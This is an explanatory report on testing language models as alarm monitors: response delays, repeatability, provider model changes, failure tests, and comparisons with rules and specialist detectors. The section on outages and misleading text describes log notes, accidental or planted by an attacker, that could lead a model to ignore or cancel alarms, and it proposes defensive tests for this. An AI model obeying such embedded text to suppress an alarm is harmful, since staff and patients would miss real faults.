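An alarm that arrives too late counts as a miss, so the slowest calls matter more than the median response time. Suppose model A has a median response time of 20 seconds but takes over 60 seconds on 5% of calls, while model B has a median of 40 seconds and takes over 60 seconds on 0.1%. With a 60-second limit, A would be late for 50 of every 1,000 deviations and B for one.

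Late answers also count towards the allowed miss rate. If model A fails to recognise 3% of deviations, and its slow calls are unrelated to those errors, it misses 7.9% in total, which is more than the 5.3% allowed in one version of the petrol-tank example. Agents that make several calls in a row are more likely to stall. If each of six calls has a 2% chance of stalling, 11% of the agent's answers will stall.

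Slow answers are likeliest during a serious fault, when many alarms arrive together. If alarms arrive at random, the model handles one at a time and its processing time varies widely, a standard approximation for the average wait is:

average wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the model is busy. With an average processing time of 20 seconds, the wait averages 20 seconds when the model is busy half the time, 80 seconds at 80% and 180 seconds at 90%.

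In a flood, alarms arrive faster than the model can process them, and the queue keeps growing. In the Milford Haven flood of 275 alarms, a model that took 20 seconds per alarm would have finished processing the last one about 81 minutes after it sounded. Keeping up with an alarm every 2.3 seconds would have required nine parallel calls, which a provider's rate limits might not allow. Software can shorten the queue by combining related alarms into one request.

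Testers should replay the worst alarm flood on record at its original speed and report the median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile delays, as well as the share of answers that exceed the time limit.

### Response times in published tests

Liu, Wu and Liu (2025), in *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Smart Grids*, timed GPT-OSS-20B as it checked snapshots of a simulated grid. Each snapshot held 255 measurements, and the model ran on a workstation with two graphics processors:

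| Method | Tokens | Reply time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 2,189 | 46 |
| Values, means and standard deviations | 4,287 | 68 |
| The same, plus z-scores | 5,312 | 69 |
| Z-scores alone | 2,203 | 47 |
| Z-scores and two worked examples | 6,320 | 52 |
| Z-scores and five worked examples | 11,461 | 56 |
| Fine-tuned model, z-scores alone | 2,203 | 79 |
| Hybrid | not given | under 1 |

The number of tokens is a poor guide to the delay. Adding five examples made the prompt five times as long but the reply only 19% slower, probably because the computer can process many prompt tokens at once but generates the answer one token at a time. The fine-tuned model's time includes loading the model, which a monitor in continuous use would do only once.

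At 46 seconds per snapshot, this workstation could check about 78 snapshots an hour. If the grid sent one every ten seconds, the model would have to skip more than three-quarters of them. The hybrid avoids this because its language model runs beforehand and only the deep-learning detector runs live. A plain three-sigma rule had a higher F1 than any of the methods that took 46 seconds or more.

For agents that propose corrective action, the model's processing may be a small part of the delay. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on a simulated set of mixing tanks and a simulated reactor in *From Detection to Action*. With GPT-4.1-mini, each call took two to three seconds, but a full run averaged 32.7 seconds for the tanks and 51.9 for the reactor. With GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 40.7 and 43.3 seconds. Most of the remaining time went on looking up plant knowledge, simulating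 the proposed action, checking it and repeating steps.

Retries helped GPT-4.1-mini but not GPT-4o-mini when the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average and succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and none of its runs that needed a retry recovered. After five retries, a fixed fallback policy took over. A companion paper, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), recommends limiting retries by how often the same kind of failure recurs, which would end hopeless attempts sooner.

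OperAItor's decision times varied far more. They depended on the model and on how the software checked each proposal:

| Average seconds per decision | No further check | Second call to the same model | Deterministic rules | Simulation of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (cloud) | 8 | 20 | 28 | 118 |
| Qwen3 8B (local) | 66 | 96 | 219 | 336 |
| Mistral 7B (local) | 76 | 66 | 196 | 405 |
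| Llama 3.2 3B (local) | 138 | 164 | 90 | 109 |

For GPT-5 nano with simulation, the simulator took 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions, so a faster language model would have saved little time.

Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during these decisions, but their other measurements show which delays would have been too long. If the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column fails and nobody acts, the plant stops after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the specialist detector took up to two minutes to confirm this fault, which leaves as little as 4.9 minutes to respond. GPT-5 nano's average of 8 seconds is within that limit. Mistral's average with simulation is 6.75 minutes, so its proposal could come almost two minutes after the plant had stopped.

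### Why identical readings can get different answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness from a model's answers, but the answers can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

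A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of these additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Thinking Machines, the AI company that published it, sent one question to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

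Rounding changes which token a model chooses only when the top two scores are almost equal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a very small Qwen model's choices when it processed text alone and in batches of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, all of them among the 4.3% with the smallest gap between the top two scores. In a monitor, the alarms most likely to change are therefore those where the top two scores are closest.

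Engineers can prevent this variation by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time to process 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Customers of a commercial service usually can't make this change, and many can't even set the temperature. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models in October 2026, each through two services. Eight of the fourteen model-service pairs rejected a temperature of zero, and the four from Google accepted the setting but ignored it.

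Each model had to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement, and to quote its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 requests five times a day for two days. Twelve of the fourteen combinations changed at least one verdict. Some of the results within a single day were:

| Model and service | Requests with a changed verdict (of 70) | Requests with different evidence (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
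| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Microsoft Azure | 10 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Amazon Bedrock | 10 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, either Google service | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, on Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent verdicts within each day, but one or two, depending on the service, changed overnight, which a one-day test would have missed. Suzuki's employer sells a system that gives repeatable answers, which is a reason to check the comparison with the employer's own server. The task involved long documents instead of sensor readings, so verdicts in a plant could change at quite a different rate.

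Clinical results can vary between identical runs enough to affect a decision about whether to use a model. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) describes five identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero on 43 clips. Recall ranged from 58.3% to 75.0% (7 to 9 of the 12 positive cases). The same paper reports that 16% to 21% of clips changed label across three runs of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

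### Measuring repeatability

The basic test is to send exactly the same request many times:

1. Choose recorded cases that include clear deviations, clearly normal periods and deviations close to the smallest size that needs a response.
2. Save each complete request, including any search results, so that only the model's answer can change.
3. Send each request at least 20 times, spread over several days and through the service that the live system will use.
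4. Repeat some of the calls while the server is as busy as it would be in an alarm flood.
5. Compare the decision, the stated cause and the cited readings separately. Count a missing or unreadable answer as a disagreement.

The fourth step matters even for a model on the site's own server. When Suzuki sent requests to Gemma from eight sources at once without fixing the order of additions, the verdict changed on 5 of 70 requests. The effect of batching can also depend on prompt length. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests with batches of eight, batching changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of cases with 384-token texts, but in none with 512-token texts. The test should therefore include prompts of every length the live system might produce.

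A simple measure of repeatability is the share of cases that get the same decision on every run. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) reports this alongside Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Neither measures whether the decisions are right, since a model that always answered "normal" would be perfectly consistent but miss every deviation.

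Results for deviations, normal periods and borderline cases should stay separate, because an average can hide a few very unstable cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models that compared written answers changed about 14% of their verdicts on average when asked again. Many verdicts never changed, while others were close to a coin flip. These tests used a temperature of 1, so they included deliberate randomness.

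A few identical answers are weak evidence that a model's output is repeatable. Suzuki notes that five in a row show only that the chance of a different answer is at most 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty in a row lower that limit to 14%, and reaching 1% takes about 300.

### Longer reasoning, votes, local models and fast rules

Many current models can generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This takes time, but shortening the reasoning can make the answers less stable. Suzuki retested eight combinations at their lowest reasoning setting, and the number of changed verdicts rose in seven. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI, it rose from 14 requests to 42. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that when reasoning is long, small rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of reasoning. A site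 should test several settings and rule out any that exceed the time limit.

Majority voting helps most when the model is already usually right. If independent calls each have a 90% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. If each call has a 55% chance, the majority is right only 57% of the time. If the model recognises a certain deviation only 20% of the time, voting increases misses from 80% to 90%.

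Even large votes can be unstable. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared pairs of votes, each with 50 answers to the same question, and found that the winning answer could differ between the two. Test conditions differed slightly within each pair, which may explain some of the changes. Voting also at least triples the number of calls, which could lengthen the queue during an alarm flood.

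A smaller local model isn't necessarily faster, as the OperAItor times show. Its main advantages are that it keeps working without an internet connection and changes only when the site changes it. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues suggests that cloud models suit decisions that can wait tens of seconds, while faster processes need a local model or stored answers.

Some specialised models are much quicker because they return a decision and a probability instead of text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one such model, Jev, had a median response time of about 0.2 seconds. It was grading written answers, so this result is not evidence of whether it can recognise a failing pump.

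The safest way to gain time is to let a fast rule raise the alarm and have the model add information afterwards. In the ten-minute example, the rule confirms the alarm after three minutes and the operator starts work immediately. The slow agent's explanation typically arrives a minute and a half later, which is too late to determine whether the alarm sounds but may still be useful. This arrangement doesn't help with deviations that the rule misses, where the full delay still applies.

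### Alarms that flicker

Small variations in a model's answers can make an alarm switch on and off even when the readings are steady. Suppose a model checks a borderline reading every minute and answers "alarm" half the time, at random. It would start a new alarm about 15 times an hour.

The verdicts of decision models can be unstable only when the probability is close to the threshold. Over five runs on one set of chemistry answers, Jev changed about 3% of its verdicts, all in cases where its average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent the same requests twice to five decision models. Four always repeated their decision and the fifth did so 96% of the time, but the probabilities changed by as much as 0.11.

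Hysteresis works here as it does for a pressure reading. An alarm could switch on at a probability of 0.5 and clear only below 0.3, a margin wider than any of those shifts. If the model gives no usable probability, the software can keep the alarm on until five consecutive answers are "normal". In the coin-flip example, this rule would cut new alarms from 15 an hour to about one, but it would also keep the alarm on for at least five minutes after the problem had gone.

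### When the provider changes the model

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary changes by a provider can leave a model's name referring to a different configuration from the one that was tested. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked small shifts in token probabilities and detected 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, so choosing an open model does not guarantee stability if another company runs it.

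Running the model locally prevents unannounced changes, but upgrades can still alter its answers. When Suzuki moved the Gemma system to a different type of graphics processor, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. A site should therefore record the hardware and server settings it tested, as well as the model.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic checks that block an update if it fails defined safety or performance standards. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues advise replaying recorded faults after every update and logging the exact model version with each decision. They also warn that an update is more likely to break the format of the answers than the reasoning behind them.

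Suppose a site replays 200 recorded cases ten times before an update, and each time between one and four decisions differ from the agreed reference. If 15 differ after the update, it has probably changed the model's behaviour. If only three differ but one is a serious deviation that the model now classifies as normal, engineers should repeat that case many times before accepting the update. Providers may not announce changes, so the site should also run a smaller set of borderline cases every day.

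The site cannot block a change that the provider of a hosted model has already made. It can only stop using the model's answers until the model passes its tests again, so the alarms have to work without the model.

### Outages, bad data and misleading text

Testers should cause each kind of failure deliberately, on a copy of the system or with staff ready to take over. The original alarm should reach a person every time:

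| Failure | Test | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Disconnect the model in a quiet period and again during a flood | Send every alarm to staff and warn them that the model is unavailable |
| Timeout | Hold back answers until after the limit | Send the alarm at the limit, and do not let a late answer withdraw it |
| Malformed output | Return empty, cut-off or contradictory answers and unknown labels | Treat the answer as missing and send the alarm |
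| Missing data | Remove one sensor, then a whole group | Send the alarm and mark the missing readings |
| Stale data | Stop the data feed so that old readings remain | Send the alarm with the age of the readings, and report the failed feed |
| Instruction-like text | Add harmless notes that resemble commands to the logs | Send the alarm whatever the text tells the model to do |

A model used as the primary detector has no original alarm to pass on, so the existing rules should keep running beside it, and any of these failures should raise its own alarm. Software can also send the model a known deviation every hour to check that it still detects one, because a connection test would not reveal a model that responds promptly but always outputs "normal".

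Some of these failures happened during Suzuki's tests. Seventy-eight calls to Anthropic's service failed because the account ran out of credit, and Azure rejected 12 because of a rate limit. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna ran out of space before giving a readable answer on 53 of 1,400 calls. Retrying may not fix a malformed answer. In the autism-screening study, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty response for the same clip in three of the five runs.

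Stale data is dangerous because a frozen reading can look steady. Ordinary code should compare each reading's timestamp with the current time before the reading reaches the model, because the model is unlikely to be a reliable check. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models detect that stored information is out of date, and every model in a repeated-call check scored well below 60%. Log entries can also go out of date, as when a technician replaced the faulty pressure sensor without closing the entry.

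Text in a log can mislead a model without anyone intending it. A note might tell colleagues to ignore low-flow alarms during Tuesday's pump test, and the model might still follow it on Wednesday. An attacker could also plant misleading text. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the logs may help, but giving it no way to cancel an alarm is a stronger protection. Testers should run each case with and without the misleading text and check that the alarm reaches staff both times.

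Safe defaults create extra work for staff. If the language model in the sepsis system COMPOSER-LLM failed and the hospital went back to the original detector, nurses would get about four times as many false alarms. A site should check beforehand that its staff can handle the unfiltered alarms for as long as an outage might last.

Recovery from a lost connection also needs a test. If the software sends all the waiting requests when the connection comes back, new alarms will queue behind old ones that staff have already dealt with. The software should record the old requests as unanswered and start with the current readings.

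## Comparing the model with rules and specialist detectors

A language model can pass all of these tests and still perform worse than the rule a site already uses, so the site has to run both on the same cases to compare them. Published comparisons are less useful than they appear because many give one side an advantage.

### What makes a comparison fair

All the detectors should receive the same data. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared three small language models with Wazuh, a program that applies fixed rules to computer security logs. Henshaw and Karmakar ran ordinary logins and simulated attacks on a test network and condensed them into 75 scenarios, 51 of which were suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B caught 45 of the 51 with two false alarms, while Wazuh caught 16 with one false alarm.

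But Wazuh read the raw logs, while the models read a written description of each scenario, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. Much of a detector's work is picking such events out of the logs. The prompt also listed seven signs of suspicious behaviour and included the severity scale the researchers had used to label the scenarios. Wazuh used only its predefined rules, although an engineer could have added one for that login pattern. Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that their experiment can't show that the models' reasoning caused the improvement.

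The model and the rule should also have the same time limit. If the model takes 90 seconds to answer, the rule should get any readings that arrive in those 90 seconds. In the 2015 heart-rhythm competition, the best entries suppressed 8% of true alarms, but only 1% when they had 30 more seconds of data. Waiting could therefore explain part of a slow model's advantage.

Engineers should also put as much work into the rule as into the prompt. If they revise the prompt ten times on development data, they should have ten attempts at the rule. The Hitachi team's rule flagged nearly every window, so a model could match it without being able to detect anything. Thresholds should be set on separate data and stay fixed during the test. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) mostly sets them at the level that 5% of training scores exceed, so the test labels don't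 affect the choice. This is fair but may not be usable, because if 5% of normal readings exceed the threshold, a detector that makes one decision a minute will raise about 72 false alarms a day.

The detectors should then be compared at the same number of false alarms. Kampourakis and colleagues compared their physical rules with Isolation Forest, a standard statistical detector, on BATADAL, a dataset of attacks on a water network. They gave both the same windows of data and grouped flagged windows into alarms in the same way. The physical rules raised 21 false alarms and Isolation Forest raised 127, but Isolation Forest had higher recall. To tell which is better, the researchers would have to increase Isolation Forest's threshold until it also raised 21 false alarms, then compare recall.

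A system that combines several tools should have to beat the best of them alone. The hybrid in the IEEE 14-bus study had the best overall balance, but it missed three more deviations than its deep-learning detector did alone.

Finally, the test should use the model that the site intends to run. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 35 security alerts, 30 of them false. GPT-5 recognised all 30 false alerts, while the older GPT-4o-mini recognised only 14. Each caught four of the five real alerts, but five is too few to compare their miss rates.

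### Sentinel against two rules

A more thorough comparison comes from AnsibleHealth, a US company that monitors chronically ill patients at home. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested the company's agent, Sentinel, on 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight from 340 patients on one weekday. They ran the test afterwards, so it did not affect anyone's care.

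Sentinel uses Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. For each reading, it chooses among 21 tools, most of which retrieve information such as diagnoses, medicines, past readings and clinical notes. It called about ten tools per reading on average, and they returned only information that existed when the patient took the reading. It then assigned one of four levels:

- emergency: contact the patient within 60 minutes
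- urgent: contact the patient within 24 hours
- monitor: review within 14 days
- not an issue: do nothing.

Six doctors and nurse practitioners provided the reference answers. Three of them graded each reading, and the researchers used the majority grade. They left out 33 readings on which all three disagreed. Of the remaining 467 readings, 104 were actionable, meaning that the majority called them emergencies (24) or urgent (80).

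The researchers also ran two rules on the same readings. The fixed thresholds flagged a reading as urgent if it met any of more than 20 conditions, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140 or a weight gain of more than 1 kg in a day. The adaptive rule compared each reading with the patient's own average over the past 30 days. The paper's appendix gives the full counts for both rules, which allow a direct comparison:

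| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labelled as emergencies | 23 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Actionable readings flagged | 92 of 104 (88%) | 102 of 104 (98%) | 19 of 104 (18%) |
| Other readings wrongly escalated | 52 of 363 (14%) | 148 of 363 (41%) | 22 of 363 (6%) |
| Share of flagged readings that were actionable | 64% | 41% | 46% |

Compared with the fixed thresholds, Sentinel wrongly escalated 96 fewer readings but missed ten more actionable ones, or about ten fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Over 1,000 readings, that would be about 206 fewer false alarms and 21 more misses. At least 11 of Sentinel's 12 misses were urgent readings rather than emergencies, and a later reading might have revealed the same problem. However, clinicians wanted someone to contact these patients within a day.

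Sentinel distinguishes real problems from false ones and isn't just less sensitive than the fixed thresholds. If staff had discarded the thresholds' alarms at random until only 52 false ones were left, about 36 real ones would have remained, whereas Sentinel kept 92.

Stricter thresholds might also have done much better than random discarding. The rule treated a systolic pressure of 141 as urgent, although 45% of the patients had a diagnosis of hypertension. A limit of 160 might have removed many false alarms and few real ones. The researchers could have tightened the thresholds on separate data until the rule wrongly escalated 14% of the other readings, as Sentinel did. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of Sentinel's advantage a better rule could match.

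### Emergencies and personal baselines

The clearest difference is in the emergencies. The fixed thresholds caught all 24 but gave them the same "urgent" label as 226 other readings, so staff would not have known whom to call first.

This was partly because of how the researchers built the rule. Most of its conditions could only produce the label "urgent". It also included a version of a hospital early-warning score, which required 7 points for an emergency. Each vital sign could score at most 3 points, and each home device measured at most two of the scored signs, so no reading could score more than 6 and the rule could never report an emergency. An engineer could add emergency limits for extreme readings, and a site should test that version before concluding that only a language model can identify emergencies.

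Sentinel labeled 56 of the 467 readings as emergencies, but a majority of the clinicians agreed on only 23 of them. At the same rates, a service that received 1,000 readings a day would have to contact about 120 patients within an hour, 71 of them for readings that most clinicians did not consider emergencies.

The adaptive rule had the opposite problem, rating 11 of the 24 emergencies "not an issue" and another seven "monitor". A personal baseline can make a dangerous state look normal if the patient has been in it for weeks. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure has averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 12. A reading of 205 is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average, so the baseline comparison would not flag it. The rule also needed at least ten earlier readings and rated everything "not an issue" until it had them, which is an unsafe default for a new patient.

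The medical record seems to have helped Sentinel mainly by letting it dismiss false alarms. Sentinel did not find more actionable readings than the fixed thresholds. In one published case, an 87-year-old woman had gained about 5 kg in roughly two days, soon after leaving hospital. Most of the clinicians saw no issue, but Sentinel rated the reading urgent. Two doctors who later reviewed the case agreed that it needed attention. However, the fixed thresholds covered any gain of more than 2 kg in two days, so they should have flagged the reading too.

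This suggests it would be safer for the fixed thresholds to raise the alarm and Sentinel to sort the queue. Staff would still see 102 of the 104 actionable readings, and most of the emergencies would move to the front. But staff would save no checking time, because all 148 false alarms would stay in the queue.

### Weaknesses of the Sentinel study

AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and all the authors worked there, including its founder and chief executive, who designed the system. The six clinicians who supplied the reference answers were also authors. They graded the readings without seeing Sentinel's answers, which limits potential bias but doesn't replace an independent test.

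The reference answers are also uncertain. All three clinicians agreed on only 43% of readings. When clinicians regraded some of their readings, they chose the same level 76% of the time on average. Some of Sentinel's answers may therefore have been wrongly scored as correct or incorrect.

The researchers looked for errors only among the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. Two doctors reviewed these readings and eventually agreed that the majority had rated all 17 too low. But the doctors had read Sentinel's reasoning, which may have persuaded them. A fairer review would hide that reasoning and include readings that Sentinel rated below the majority, as well as some that both rated the same.

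The paper also reports that Sentinel beat individual clinicians. When the researchers compared each clinician with the two colleagues who had graded the same reading, the clinicians identified 24 of 40 emergencies and Sentinel identified 39. But the tasks differed, as the clinicians typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on a prepared summary, while Sentinel searched the records for a minute or more. Some clinicians also used the emergency label very rarely. One clinician identified only one of eight emergencies but flagged 20 of 21 actionable readings.

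Sentinel took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading. A quarter of the readings took more than 131 seconds, even though the researchers describe a 120-second limit, so a hospital should check what happens when the limit expires. These delays are short compared with the 60 minutes allowed for contacting a patient in an emergency. In a separate test, Sentinel assessed 100 readings five times each at its default temperature of 1, and gave the same level all five times for 83 of them. Agreement was weakest for urgent readings.

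The study did not measure whether patients did better. For a company that already checks home readings within hours, it is good evidence that an agent can reduce false alarms, but it would not justify switching off the fixed thresholds.

### When the model ignores a better diagnosis

Sentinel gathered its own evidence, but other systems give a language model a specialist detector's diagnosis and let the model decide. Donghwan Kim tested this arrangement in October 2026 with seven recent models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. Three of his five datasets contain vibration recordings from bearings, one comes from a machine that etches computer chips, and one from the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant.

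The main test used 150 runs of the simulated plant, 25 normal and 25 for each of five faults. The specialist was a simple statistical classifier trained on 300 other runs. Each model diagnosed each run three times. The first two prompts were identical and contained a summary of 52 plant variables. The third also included the specialist's diagnosis.

The repeat is necessary because a model may change its answer without new information. In 99 cases, a model was right at first and the specialist was wrong. In these cases, the models never gave the specialist's wrong answer on the repeat, but they did so 14 times when the prompt included the diagnosis. Kim could therefore attribute those errors to the advice rather than to chance.

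On average, the models alone were right 64.67% of the time, the models with the specialist's diagnosis 77.43%, and the specialist alone 83.33%. Kim's counts show where the combination lost accuracy:

| Right before they were combined | Cases | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 155 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 |
| Total | 1,050 | 813 |

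At least one source was right in 974 of the 1,050 cases, so a method that picks between the two answers could be at most 92.76% accurate. No real system could reach that figure reliably, since that would require knowing which source was wrong. The maximum may also be unusually high here because Kim chose a specialist that disagreed with the models often enough to study.

The models ignored 140 of the 295 correct specialist diagnoses that would have fixed their errors, but accepted only 15 of the 99 wrong ones that contradicted a right answer. The counts differ partly because the specialist was more accurate than the models, so there were three times as many useful corrections to ignore as harmful ones to accept. But the models also ignored useful corrections at a higher rate (47%) than they accepted harmful ones (15%). If they had ignored only 15% of the useful corrections, the combination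 would have been right about 86% of the time, more often than the specialist alone.

The prompt's wording may have contributed, since it described the specialist's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence". However, telling the models to weigh both sources did not help, because they accepted fewer wrong diagnoses (6) but ignored more correct ones (161). When the prompt also reminded them of their own first answer, they accepted no wrong diagnoses but ignored 215 correct ones, and accuracy fell to 72.2%. In a test of four of the models, more reasoning raised the models' own accuracy by 5.2 percentage points but the combined accuracy by only 2.2, a gain that could be due to chance.

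Two of the models failed in opposite ways. Claude Opus 5.5 alone was as accurate as the specialist, at 83.3%, but it accepted none of the specialist's 15 useful corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 useful corrections but also 9 of 12 wrong diagnoses. Its combined accuracy was 84.0%, which is one more correct run than the specialist achieved. A site therefore has to test the exact model and specialist it plans to combine.

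### The specialist's false alarms

Overall accuracy hides a serious weakness in this specialist. Kim reports how often each source diagnosed a fault in a normal run, and the accuracy on faulty runs follows from his other figures:

| | Right fault named, faulty runs | Fault reported, normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 114 of 125 (91%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Language models alone | 512 of 875 (59%) | 8 of 175 (5%) |
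| Models with the specialist's diagnosis | 655 of 875 (75%) | 17 of 175 (10%) |

Five-sixths of the test runs contained a fault, which favours a source that reports faults readily. If only one run in 100 contained a fault and these rates held, the ranking would reverse, with the models alone right about 95% of the time, the combination 90% and the specialist 44%.

The specialist should therefore diagnose faults only after another detector has established that something is wrong. The result doesn't show that the language models are better detectors, because they often named the wrong fault, and engineers could retrain the specialist or raise its threshold for a plant where faults are rare. A site should compare the sources separately for detection and diagnosis.

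The bearing tests gave less clear results. Kim made 22 comparisons between a combination and the better of its two parts. The combination was clearly better in one, clearly worse in three and not clearly different in the other 18.

Better evidence made the models less likely to follow bad advice in one of the bearing datasets. Kim gave them the strength of the vibration at the frequencies that damage to each bearing part would produce, instead of a general summary of the vibration. Among cases that a model diagnosed correctly with either kind of evidence, the share it got wrong after bad advice fell from 34% to 10% on average, adjusted for changes that also occurred in the repeat.

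On another bearing dataset, the same kind of change reduced missed faults from 48% to under 1% but increased false alarms on healthy bearings from 26% to 88%. Accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 51.4%, so that figure alone would not have revealed either change.

In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026), a specialist model on its own also outperformed GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as clinicians. The researchers trained it on intensive-care records from 27,062 patients to predict outcomes such as death or the need for a ventilator. Using its predictions increased the gap between recall and the false-positive rate by an average of 12% for clinicians and 16% for the language models. A hospital should still check whether pairing the specialist with clinicians or a language model beats the specialist alone,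 because these gains are relative to clinicians and language models working without it.

### Security alerts within a fixed budget

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides a sounder security comparison than the Wazuh study. Canale simulated the logs of a large technology company, including 26 types of attack and harmless events that resemble them. Every detector received the same stream of events, and Canale mainly measured the share of attacks each one found within a limit of ten false alarms a day.

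The measured gain from a specialist detector depended heavily on the baseline. A set of untuned rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and it found none within the budget. Canale added exceptions for normal activity to a more advanced set of rules, as a security team would, and this set found 52% within the budget. The best specialist detector, which combines weak signals about linked people and machines, found 71%. Comparing it only with the untuned rules would have put its gain at 71 percentage points instead of 19.

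Canale also chose thresholds on three simulated periods and tested them on seven others. The leading detectors kept most of their advantage, but each exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven test periods. A threshold that meets the false-alarm limit during development may exceed it later, so a site should leave some margin.

When Gemini 4 filtered every alert from a simpler specialist detector, false alarms fell from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but 12 of the 39 attacks the detector had found no longer reached an analyst. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, the filter removed about 44 false alarms, fewer than four for each attack it filtered out.

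A stricter design worked much better. It used the better detector, sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini dismiss other alerts only when its stated confidence was high. COMPOSER-LLM similarly protects its strongest sepsis alarms. Over three simulated periods, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the system still found 61% of attacks. Only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on Gemini's decision, and none was lost. In three new periods, the system missed four attacks because of Gemini's decisions and found 57% of attacks overall.

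Much of the improvement came from the better detector. In one simulated period, with the same model filtering the alarms, 37% of attacks were still flagged with the simpler detector and 67% with the better one, each with 3.3 false alarms a day. Raising the detector's threshold could also have removed some of the false alarms without a language model. In Canale's main tests, which had fewer unusual but harmless events, the best detector still found 65% of attacks when limited to one false alarm a day. The most useful comparison would be whether Gemini still finds more attacks than the better detector when the detector's threshold is set to allow 5.8 false alarms a day.

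No design was good at detecting unfamiliar attacks. The full system found 88% of the attack types that Canale had used to tune its rules but only 17% of the others. On real login records from a single source, Canale's detectors found almost nothing within the budget. The simulation records every system and links every identity, so its results are closer to a best case than to what a typical company should expect.

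### Which detector suits which task

A numerical rule is enough when engineers can define the danger in terms of the readings. A fixed limit suits a pressure that must not exceed 4.00 bar, and CUSUM suits a slow drift. If the danger lies in how several sensors' readings change together, a specialist detector trained on normal data is the better starting point, as it was in the spacecraft tests.

A language model can still help to build such a detector. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* reports that, by one measure, programs written by Opus 4.8 ranked first on 5 of 16 datasets, while Time-RCD, an existing time-series model, ranked first on 4. On data from the SWaT water-treatment plant, programs written by GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81.4, compared with 69.4 for Time-RCD. Engineers can therefore compare model-written detectors with existing ones on their site's own data before choosing one.

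Context helps when the same reading can mean different things. An oxygen level of 89% may be usual for one patient with lung disease but alarming for another patient. The best evidence so far, from Sentinel and the sepsis system, is that records help a model dismiss false alarms or rank alarms. There is much less evidence that records help a model find deviations that a good numerical detector misses.

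Context can't make up for readings that don't distinguish two faults. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026) used Qwen 3.5, a large open model, to check another system's classifications. It confirmed or rejected them with 91% precision. But when it classified one physically ambiguous kind of event by itself, its first choice was right only 7% of the time.

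These results suggest different starting points for different tasks:

| Task | Start with | Possible role for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| React when a reading crosses a known danger limit | A fixed rule | Explain the alarm afterwards |
| Detect a slow drift in one sensor | CUSUM | Draft and compare detection rules offline |
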